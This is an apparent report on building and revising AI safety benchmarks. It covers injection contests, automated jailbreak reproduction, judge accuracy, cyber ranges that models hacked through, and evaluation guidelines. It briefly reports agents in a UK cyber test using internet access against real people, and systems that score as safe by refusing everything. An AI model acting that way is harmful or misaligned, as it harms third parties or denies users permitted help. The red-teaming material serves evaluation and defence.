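Each test case needs an ordinary task with a known correct answer, in two versions that differ only in whether they contain the attack. For agents, it also needs a way to check what actually happened. Each of the 819 cases in *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control a computer, describes success and failure in terms of both what the model says and the state of the machine. Each case also includes the steps for restoring the machine afterwards, so that one test can't affect the next.

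Test writers often produce many wordings of the same few attacks. *On Task, Off Track* warns that resistance to many instructions aimed at one outcome does not show resistance to instructions aimed at other outcomes. For service disruption, 500 wordings of one decoy puzzle would test only one of 13 types. The results would be correlated across nearly all the cases.

Another mistake is to tune attacks on the same tasks used for scoring. The attacks then succeed less often on new tasks. Testers can avoid this by holding some tasks back while they develop the attacks, as the US government did in its hijacking test.

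An update that adds cases is also a good opportunity to repair old ones. According to the catalogue entry for *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) fixed bugs and removed low-quality tasks when it extended AgentDojo with tests of mass data theft and remote code execution.

Three scoring problems deserve a check before anyone trusts the results.

The first is a judge that misclassifies outcomes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an automatic judge marked 6,642 replies to attacks as harmful, but human labellers agreed with it on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these replies, and averaging their scores did not help. The sample is harder to judge than normal use because it excludes every reply the first judge marked as safe, many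 of which were plain refusals.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from such errors. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 harmless replies. The study corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. If the success rate rises with the number of attempts but the share confirmed by people stays flat, that is a strong sign of a bad judge.

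Service disruption is easier to score in this respect because a program can count tokens and seconds. Only correctness may need a judge, and tasks with short, fixed answers don't need one.

A model can also pass because it lacks the ability to carry out the attack, as web agents often did on the WASP benchmark. In a service-disruption test, for example, a model that cannot produce more than 2,000 tokens will look very resistant to attacks that cause overlong reasoning. Low scores on ordinary tasks and many partly successful attacks suggest this problem. Testers can check for it directly by having the user openly ask for a harmless version of the attacker's action. If the model can't do it even then, the test has not measured its resistance.

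Finally, a system can improve its score by refusing everything. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on an updated version of AIR-BENCH 2024, the benchmark built on AIR 2024's list of 314 risks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. They scored 1.00 even for advice in heavily regulated industries, where many other models scored below 0.10. The study did not measure how often the same filters block harmless requests. The companies may also have blocked the accounts that sent the prompts, which would produce the same scores. Sending a few hundred harmless prompts from those accounts would distinguish between a careful filter, an overcautious one and a blocked account.

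*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that learn as they work. An agent that accepts fewer updates or retrieves less from memory may look safer only because it does less. Benchmarks should therefore report the completion rate on ordinary tasks alongside every attack result.

### How large the pilot should be

A pilot should include several models because an attack's success rate can vary widely between them. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026), one jailbreak never worked against GPT-OSS-120B, worked 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and always worked against Qwen3-14B. At least one model should be known to be vulnerable. Otherwise, if every model passes, the tester can't tell whether the models are strong or the test is broken.

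The number of trials depends on how rare a failure the pilot needs to detect. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 600 trials, the upper 95% limit is about 0.5%, the same as the limit given earlier for the 600 conversations with the chatbot Ash. This limit is one-sided; a standard two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/*n*.

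In the injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues measured success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt across models. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a pilot would need about 35 attempts against the most vulnerable model and about 600 against the most resistant. With only 100 attempts, there would be about a 61% chance that none succeeded against the most resistant model.

Running 600 trials per model is a reasonable starting point, but with 13 attack types that is only about 46 trials per type. Seeing no failures on one type is then still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.5%. Claiming a rate below 0.5% for every type would take 7,800 trials per model.

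Repeated trials also count for less than new ones. If the 600 trials consist of 30 attacks tried 20 times each, the results within each attack will tend to agree. For *m* repeats with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 600 trials provide as much information as about 57 independent trials, so the upper limit rises from 0.5% to about 5%.

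When the model fails some trials, the tester needs an ordinary confidence interval. For example, 19 failures in 600 independent trials give a rate of 3.2% and an interval of roughly 2% to 5%. This interval distinguishes the model from one that fails 10% of the time, but not from one that fails 4% of the time.

For service disruption, the tester must also decide how large an increase in tokens counts as a failure, since a model's token use varies even without an attack. One way is to run each ordinary task twice with no attack and choose a threshold that the increase between runs almost never exceeds. If the token count rarely more than doubles between two normal runs, a fivefold increase under attack is a safe definition of failure. The report should give the median increase along with the share of failures, because a figure such as "up to 46 times" describes only the largest effect. In OverThink's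 headline results, the largest increase was 46-fold on one set of questions but only 12-fold on another.

### When to accept the new tests

The criteria should be fixed before the pilot, or the team will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. A reasonable set would be:

- At least one model fails, and the failures largely disappear in the control runs.
- On a sample of replies to these particular attacks, people confirm at least 90% of the failures that the scorer reports, and find few that it missed.
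- A dummy model that refuses every request does not come out on top.
- Success rates on held-out tasks match those on the development tasks, within the margin of error.
- Two people working separately assign at least 85% of the cases to the same category.
- Every attack type on the list either has enough cases or carries the label "untested".

The percentages are a matter of judgement. Iyer and colleagues' two experts agreed on the cell for 86% of attacks, so 85% is achievable. However, they agreed on only 11 of 15 service-disruption attacks, so that category may need clearer definitions before it can pass. The dummy model takes a few minutes to build and would expose any benchmark that rewards refusal alone.

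### Letting software add attacks

Writing and checking tests by hand takes weeks, so several teams have tried to automate it. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores them for novelty and reported success. It then writes code for the promising attacks and tries them on part of HarmBench. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the system revises the code. The system started with four attacks devised by people and added eight more.

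Adding the new attacks raised the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B somewhat, from 75% with the four original attacks to 82% with both sets. The new attacks alone reached 78%. Zhou and colleagues claim the highest success rates on all four models they tested, but on GPT-4o a rival method reached 76%, compared with 69% for theirs. They used HarmBench both to check new attacks and for the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the attacks to that benchmark. They also warn of overfitting to particular models and test setups.

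The system's judge looks only for harmful content. It would presumably give an attack on service a success rate near zero, so the attack would fail the 30% check. An attack that works 5% of the time would also fail, although a real attacker could try it repeatedly.

*Jailbreak Foundry* focuses on reproducing published attacks faithfully. One AI agent turns a paper into a plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line, accepting it only if nothing is missing or different. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The reproduced attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than those in the original papers.

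That average understates the errors because large gaps in both directions cancel out. The typical gap was almost 6 points, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10, ranging from 16 points too low to 20 too high. The system makes a second attempt when a copy falls more than 10 points short, but not when it does much better than the original, as happened in four of the six largest gaps. A copy that works too well is also unfaithful, and would make models look weaker than the published attack does.

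In a test on five attacks, the average success rate was 86% when the system could consult the original code and 67% when it had only the paper. Developers who add an attack from a paper alone should therefore consider that a low success rate may come from an error in their implementation.

The resulting tests found weaknesses that a smaller set would have missed. Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 9% of the time on average, and half of them never worked. But one worked 82% of the time and another 51%. Without those two, the average would have been about 5% and the model would have looked consistently strong.

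But all 30 attacks are text jailbreaks, so they add more tests to a part of the grid that HarmBench already covers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot change its own shared framework, so attacks on images, on a model's internals or on anything else outside that framework still need manual engineering. The framework logs costs, but success in the main comparison is based on GPT-4o's verdict on the answer, so it would also miss service disruption.

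*AIR-BENCH Live* automates updates to the list of harms. It searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules, matches them to existing risks and proposes additions for people to review. One run expanded the list from 314 to 335 risks, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. New prompts replaced the old ones, and the average safety score fell by 0.06. The system can add only the most specific categories, under existing headings, so people still have to make larger changes to the structure.

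*AgenticEval* (2025) uses each model's failures to write more targeted tests for it. This helps find weaknesses, but models' scores aren't comparable when they come from different tests. A developer who uses such a system to build a benchmark should freeze the resulting tests and run the same set on every model.

Current systems are therefore best at adding variants. They can save most of the work of keeping an existing category up to date, but a person still has to notice when an attack has a new target or defeats a different defence, and then build a way to measure it. People also need to control what the software reads. Fang and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with the test suite by hiding instructions in a paper or code repository that the agents process.

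## Releasing a revised suite

A new category can make a model look less safe when only the tests have changed. Suppose a suite has five equally weighted categories and a model fails 2% of the tests in each. The developer adds a sixth, on safety instructions lost when an agent condenses its context, and the model fails 40% of it. The average failure rate rises from 2% to

(5 × 2% + 40%) / 6 = 8.3%

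The model behaves exactly as it did before. The old suite had no test for this weakness.

The confusion gets worse if a new model comes out at the same time. Suppose the new model fails 1% of each old category and 25% of the sixth, an average of 5%. Someone comparing published averages will see a rise from 2% to 5% and conclude that safety has declined, although the new model does better in every category. Running the old model on the new suite separates the two effects:

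5% − 2% = (5% − 8.3%) + (8.3% − 2%)

The difference between 5% and 8.3% is an improvement of 3.3 percentage points between two models tested on the same suite. The 6.3-point difference between 8.3% and 2% comes from the new category, because the model is the same and only the suite changed.

### Keeping versions comparable

Five rules prevent most misreadings:

- Number every version, and quote the number with every score.
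- Report each category separately, and treat any average as secondary.
- Keep a common core of old tests unchanged.
- Re-run earlier models on the new version.
- State which past claims the new version overturns.

MLCommons requires anyone who states a system's overall grade on AILuminate, its benchmark with twelve hazard categories, to give the language, the benchmark's full name, the version number, the system and the date they retrieved the result. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* adds that any change affecting a system's end-to-end workflow makes it a different system under the benchmark. A company that replaces its content filter presumably can't keep quoting the old grade.

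Test dates matter because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, includes harmless questions that a model should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model's score on harmless prompts rising from about 37% to 57% in early November, while most other scores stayed flat. If a tester had released a new suite that week and compared the model's score with one from October, the rise would have looked like an effect of the new tests. Running the old and new suites on the same days avoids this problem.

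A system's grade can also change because the reference models change. AILuminate 1.0 compares a system's number of violations with that of several reference models, which MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes as the best open models of up to 15 billion parameters. If a system gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts and the reference models to 4%, its rate is half theirs. If MLCommons later switched to reference models that fail 1% of the time, the same system would have twice the reference rate. Publishing the raw rate next to the grade lets readers see that the system's own rate stayed the same.

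How much a tester has to run again depends on the kind of change.

| What changed | Old scores that still hold | What to run again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new category | Those in the old categories | Earlier models, on the new category |
| New cases in an old category | Those on the unchanged cases | Earlier models, on the new cases |
| A new judge or scoring rule | None | Only the scoring, if the tester stored the replies |
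| A new environment or set of tools | None in the affected tests | Earlier models, on all the affected tests |
| New reference models | Raw failure rates, but not grades | The new reference models |

Testers should choose the common core at random from each old category. A developer who keeps only the tests that the last model failed will see an improvement even from an identical model, because some of those failures happened by chance and will not recur. The core also has to be large when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent tests per model. With 500 tests, the old model would fail about ten and the new one about five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

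If a developer has withdrawn the old model, nobody can re-run it, and only the core allows comparison between versions of the suite. But the core gets less reliable with age, as its cases end up in training data. Testers can check for this by writing fresh cases of the same kind and difficulty. If a model fails 1% of the core and 6% of the fresh cases, its developers have probably fitted it to the core. Replacing perhaps a quarter of the core at each release would refresh it while keeping most of it shared between consecutive versions.

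Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's ranking of AI models by hacking ability, shows a simple way to correct past claims. The updated edition reprints the original report unchanged and adds new results in an addendum, which replaces the original rankings where noted. Release notes for a safety suite should be at least as specific about which past claims no longer hold. In the opening example, the 2% failure rate in the five old categories still stands, but a claim that the model is safe to use as an agent does not, because the old suite never tested whether the model keeps its instructions.

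### When to retire a test

The usual reasons to drop a test are that models have saturated it, it has leaked, or its attack is obsolete. Saturation can come quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

Replacing the cases can make a saturated test useful again. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, or the newer ones may be harder. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by testing a model whose training data predates both sets. If that model also does much worse on the newer vulnerabilities,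 they are harder.

MLCommons is building a system that uses measurements to decide when to replace AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons (2026) mentions several warning signs, including prompts that no longer separate models and prompts whose results have become correlated. The system draws on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare questions. A common version of the theory gives the chance that a model responds safely to a prompt as

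*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's overall safety, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information that the prompt gives about *θ* is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). A prompt that a model handles safely half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as an equally sharp prompt that it handles safely 99% of the time.

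Retiring the easiest prompts could create coverage gaps, since they may all come from one category. MLCommons plans to recalculate the balance across the twelve hazards, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language whenever it adds or removes prompts. It would then specify the next batch to fill any shortages.

Besides measuring differences between models, developers need to check that old weaknesses have not come back. The prompts that best distinguish models are the wrong ones to keep for this purpose. Developers instead need regression tests, a software engineering term for tests that repeat a check for a fault that has already been fixed. These tests provide almost no information while every model passes, but retraining a model can undo an earlier fix, and attackers can still look up old attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods and also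 ran new rounds of automated red teaming.

The report should list regression results separately from results on new tests. If a model passes 1,000 old attacks and fails 30 of 100 new tests, the combined failure rate is 2.7%, which hides the 30% failure rate on the new tests. Developers can drop an old attack once its target is gone, for instance when the product no longer has the feature it exploited. If the attack has only stopped working, it is worth keeping, though a sample of its variants may be enough.

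### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly had to build harder cybersecurity tests. It has used a set of 95 capture-the-flag challenges since 2023. By spring 2026 the leading models were passing about 70% of the hardest ones, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The institute also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps.

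One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed, in three of ten attempts.

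The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

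| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The two Astra models solved every run, one 12 of 12 and the other 11 of 11, so the share of runs solved no longer separates them. At 95% confidence, their true success rates could be as low as 78% and 76%. The models still differ in time and cost, with the newer one needing about a third of the time. Measuring effort as well as success can sometimes keep a saturated test useful. Including GPT-5.6 Sol also helped, because without its failures readers might have suspected that the new range was easier than the institute thought.

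A suite with many tasks of graded difficulty becomes outdated more gradually than a single hard task. The security company Irregular groups the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite by predicted difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), so the suite can still measure improvement in the next model. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol solved Zero Energy in none of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all of them.

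The institute ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, with no active defenders, and with a setup error that gave the models extra starting access. Correcting the error would produce a new version of the range, and the institute would have to run at least one of the same models on it to find out how much the extra access helped. Without active defenders, the range also cannot show whether a model could stay hidden from people watching for it.

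The older ranges are still worth keeping. The Last Ones may no longer measure the strongest models well, but it can show when a cheap or freely downloadable model reaches the level Mythos Preview reached in April. That matters for safety because anyone can run a downloadable model and try to remove its safeguards.

### Fixed dates or triggering events

If a range takes five months to build, developers can release a new one every quarter only by building several at once. Prompts are quicker to replace. In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to update their injection benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

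It is unclear whether they kept to that schedule. Gray Swan, which ran the original competition, has continued to hold contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company offered $300,000 in prizes in October. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of models' safety results, lists 19 contests since September 2024, or about one every six weeks, but they cover many kinds of attack. The injection benchmark has reached version 2.0, so it has probably had at least one major revision, but the version number alone doesn't show whether updates came every quarter.

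Repeating a contest does not by itself make the results comparable. In the injection competition of late 2025, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, and in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% did. The drop may not reflect progress, because the contests used different models and counted attempts differently. An attempt was one complete interaction with an agent in the first contest and one user message in the second. Gray Swan could measure progress by including a few of the 2025 models and scenarios in each new contest.

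An incident can force a change to a test suite at any time. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most work around the end of September. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. These changes were necessary, but a model tested under the new controls may score lower than an equally capable model did before, because the institute had provided internet access to match what a real attacker would have.

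Releasing revisions on fixed dates makes planning easier and stops a developer from postponing an awkward new test until after a product launch. But an attack published just after a revision would go untested for months. Updating in response to events is faster, but someone has to decide which events warrant an update, and frequent changes make it harder to compare models.

A sensible compromise is to review the suite on fixed dates and set thresholds in advance for updating sooner. A developer might commit to an early release if three leading models pass more than 95% of the tests in a category, or if a confirmed incident exposes a failure that no test in the suite could have caught. The tests should not change between releases. Tests for an urgent new attack can go into a separate supplement until the next full version, so they don't affect the main scores.

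AILuminate relies mainly on measurements to trigger prompt replacement, because MLCommons argues that replacement shouldn't wait for a scheduled date. The benchmark grew out of a version 0.5 proof of concept, which AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) covered in April 2024. Version 1.0 followed that December, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). In April 2026 MLCommons was still building the first parts of its replacement system, so there is little evidence yet about how well it works.

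### Public and private test cases

Keeping test cases private makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity. AILuminate, which keeps most of its prompts private and has others in reserve, scored 75. MLCommons develops AILuminate and so has an interest in that comparison, but public test sets clearly leak.

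In July 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, launched an evaluation programme that uses private data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers contribute datasets that NIST keeps from model developers, who can volunteer their models for testing. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, starting with quantum science, genomics and video tasks for public safety. The programme measures how well models perform these tasks, so it is a precedent for blind safety testing more than an example of it. NIST warns against generalising from its small initial set of tests. Any overall average will also shift as NIST adds datasets, for the reason given in the opening example.

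A private test becomes less private each time it is used, because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can record every prompt. AILuminate offers an online practice test as well as the official one. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the practice prompts as a random half of the full set and the official test as using the complete set. Taken literally, this means that a developer who logged the practice test would already have half of the official prompts. MLCommons describes the two datasets as statistically equivalent, which suggests comparing a system's failure rates on the practice prompts and on the rest. If it fails 1% of the practice prompts and 4% of the rest, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice test.

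MLCommons also makes agreements with AI companies so that their abuse filters don't block thousands of harmful test prompts. Without such an agreement, server-side moderation can distort the results, as it probably did in *AIR-BENCH Live* when two models got perfect scores. But an agreement also lets the company identify which traffic is a test. A tester can guard against special treatment by sending a small sample of similar prompts through ordinary accounts.

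The main drawback of keeping tests secret is that outsiders can't check them. Gray Swan's tracker launched on 1 December, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The tracker reports results on 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private. One of its first updates added injection results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version that the company had modified or protected. Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy, but readers can't examine the items to see whether they favour its own system.

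To reduce this drawback, a benchmark's owner can let an independent auditor read the private cases, publish a random sample of them, or release cases after retiring them. MLCommons publishes 1,200 demonstration prompts and argues that its methods should be open even though most prompts are not. Publishing retired cases probably has the least downside for most developers, since those cases no longer affect official scores. Outsiders would see the cases late, but they could still find badly written or mislabelled tests.

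Publishing successful attacks is riskier than publishing harmless test questions, because attackers can use them too. Dziemian and colleagues released the competition's test environment but only 95 of the successful attacks, about 1%. All 95 had worked against Qwen, an open model, and failed against every closed model. The full set went to the UK and US government institutes, and each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones.

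This limited the danger to users of closed models, but it protected Qwen users less, because Qwen's developer can train a more resistant version but can't recall copies already downloaded. The selection also makes the public sample useless for measuring closed models. The 95 attacks would almost never succeed against the closed models in the competition, because the team chose attacks that had failed against those models.

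Sharing attacks privately with companies helps them fix weaknesses, but it also leaks part of the benchmark, which contains up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. If a company trains on the attacks it received, its score may improve more than its real resistance does. The organisers could avoid this by withholding a random share of each company's attacks and using only those to score its next model.

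## What evaluation guidelines should require

Almost nothing obliges developers to follow the practices described so far. Four official texts are relevant to how they should handle coverage: two drafts from NIST, a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None sets a deadline for developers to test for a newly discovered attack, and only the EU chapter is backed by a binding law.

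### What the official texts contain

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks. The draft covers three stages of evaluation: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary. NIST invited comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version since.

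The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether several language models steered home buyers by race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations argue that the most important decisions come in the first stage of an evaluation, because even a well-run evaluation will miss discrimination if nobody decided at the start to measure it. They want evaluators to document whether their chosen benchmarks can detect unequal treatment of protected groups, and they want advice on what to do when a test uncovers harm.

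Researchers at Princeton University were more concerned with reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks may fail the same 30% every time, which its developer can work around, or a different 30% each time, which is much harder to manage. The researchers want repeated runs and reworded prompts to be basic requirements. These requirements would also help address the lack of robustness tests that Li and colleagues found among agent benchmarks. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticises the draft for giving no guidance on how often to re-evaluate a model or what should trigger a re-evaluation.

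NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, came out in August 2026, and comments closed on 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents it as a method that organisations can use as needed to design their own assessments. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, organisations first set their objectives and then decide what to measure. This order should help to expose missing conditions, such as a language that customers speak but testers don't. It does little to reveal a harm that nobody in the organisation has thought of.

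The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the EU, completed a best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The document, which has no legal force, advises evaluators to specify what a test covers and "acknowledge any excluded aspects", check whether a benchmark covers the relevant tasks, and number its versions. The network also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

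The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and guidance on building new tests. An evaluator could therefore follow it fully and still test a web-browsing agent only with exam questions. The network recommends combining automated tests with other kinds and may cover those later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) has since announced a draft on studying how much a model helps people, open for comment until 22 February. "SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence".

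### The EU code and the law behind it

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. They can use the safety chapter of the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also do so in other ways. It gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

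ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must write scenarios of how each risk they identify could cause harm. Prandi and colleagues found so few relevant questions in popular public benchmarks that a provider could hardly use them to test for all four risks.

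The code also addresses the problem of weak attackers. It requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A provider that used only fixed jailbreaks would have trouble meeting that standard.

Before release, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks. They must update it when they have reason to think its justification for accepting those risks no longer holds, such as after a serious incident or when new findings undermine their tests. The code allows a reasonable time for these updates but sets specific deadlines for incident reports, which the law firm BCLP gives as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

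Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. One applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The other applies if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. If the benchmarks don't test for a new weakness, a model that has it can score the same as a compliant model that doesn't, and might then avoid the outside evaluation most likely to reveal the weakness.

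### What researchers have proposed

Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state which risks it covers, which it excludes and what it assumes about the system's use. Only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed make their omissions clear, and that figure may be too high, because one of their examples is a benchmark that discusses data contamination, which is a weakness in the test and doesn't tell users which risks are missing.

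Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard of eight items for agent benchmarks:

- the threat model and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- the rate at which the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the developers checked any AI judge
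- how closely the scores follow general capability

Several of these items would help expose a gap. The threat model can show that the attacker was too weak, and the realism of the environment can show that a condition is missing. But the standard doesn't require developers to state which risks or attacks they left out, which a ninth item could fix. Getting developers to comply may be harder, since 26 of the 45 works in the study's comparison omit something as basic as the number of tasks or tools.

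McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined the documentation of 26 benchmarks. They identified 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it, and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies each failure's severity by its likelihood, which starts at 1. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune a model to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls to

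0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24

and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had done nothing to mitigate the problem of defining a task too broadly for any reasonable coverage. Developers can solve this by adding tests or by claiming less. That may be why RealToxicityPrompts, which tests only for toxic text, scored 59 out of 100 for comprehensiveness, while AIRBench, which covers hundreds of types of risk, scored 43. A guideline that relied on these scores would encourage honest claims, but developers could satisfy it by claiming less, without filling any coverage gaps.

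BenchRisk scores are also too subjective to serve as a legal threshold. When five team members scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 items. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark developers score themselves without providing evidence. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist for benchmark designers.

### A model rule in seven parts

The rule below combines parts of these texts and proposals with some new requirements. The deadlines are a matter of judgement.

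| Part | What the developer must do | Nearest official text | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage statement | Publish what the suite tests, what it leaves out and why | Network: acknowledge excluded aspects | Partly exists |
| Triggers | Review the suite after certain events | EU code: update the risk report when its justification fails | Exists for the report; proposal for the suite |
| Deadlines | Run a first test within 14, 30 or 90 days, depending on severity | EU code: report the gravest incidents within 2 or 5 days | Proposal |
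| Named owner | Make one person responsible for each open gap | EU code: allocate responsibility for systemic risks | Partly exists |
| Interim measures | Limit the possible harm until a test exists | EU code: mitigate the systemic risks identified | Proposal for untested risks |
| Outside review | Let independent experts judge the evidence and the omissions | EU code: independent evaluation, with two exemptions | Partly exists |
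| Earlier claims | Narrow or withdraw any safety claim that the gap undermines | EU code: update the risk report | Partly exists |

A coverage statement should name the reference list it uses and the version of that list. One candidate list for attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST is revising. The November draft (Hamin, 2026) organises attacks by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Harms that don't involve an attacker would need a second list.

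An entry can be as short as this one for an email assistant: "Hidden instructions: tested in emails and web pages, in English, against attackers who revise failed attempts. Not tested: other languages and voice messages, because the product does not support them yet." Because the entry gives the reason for the omission, anyone reading it after the company adds voice messages can see that a new test is needed.

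Five events should trigger a review:

- Someone reports an attack or failure that no existing test could have revealed.
- A confirmed incident causes harm that the suite did not anticipate.
- The product gains a tool, a language, a kind of input or a new group of users.
- The developer replaces the model with a more capable one.
- A new version of the reference list adds an entry relevant to the product.

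The deadlines apply to a first test with a control, since a finished benchmark can take months. The limit would be 14 days for failures that could contribute to mass casualties or loss of control, 30 days for serious harm to individuals or large financial losses, and 90 days for everything else.

Developers have an incentive to choose the lowest grade, so outside reviewers should be able to raise it. Any failure the developer hasn't graded within two working days should automatically go into the 14-day group. One named owner should track these dates. Otherwise, a failure that involves both an agent's memory and its payment system may wait while two teams each assume the other is handling it.

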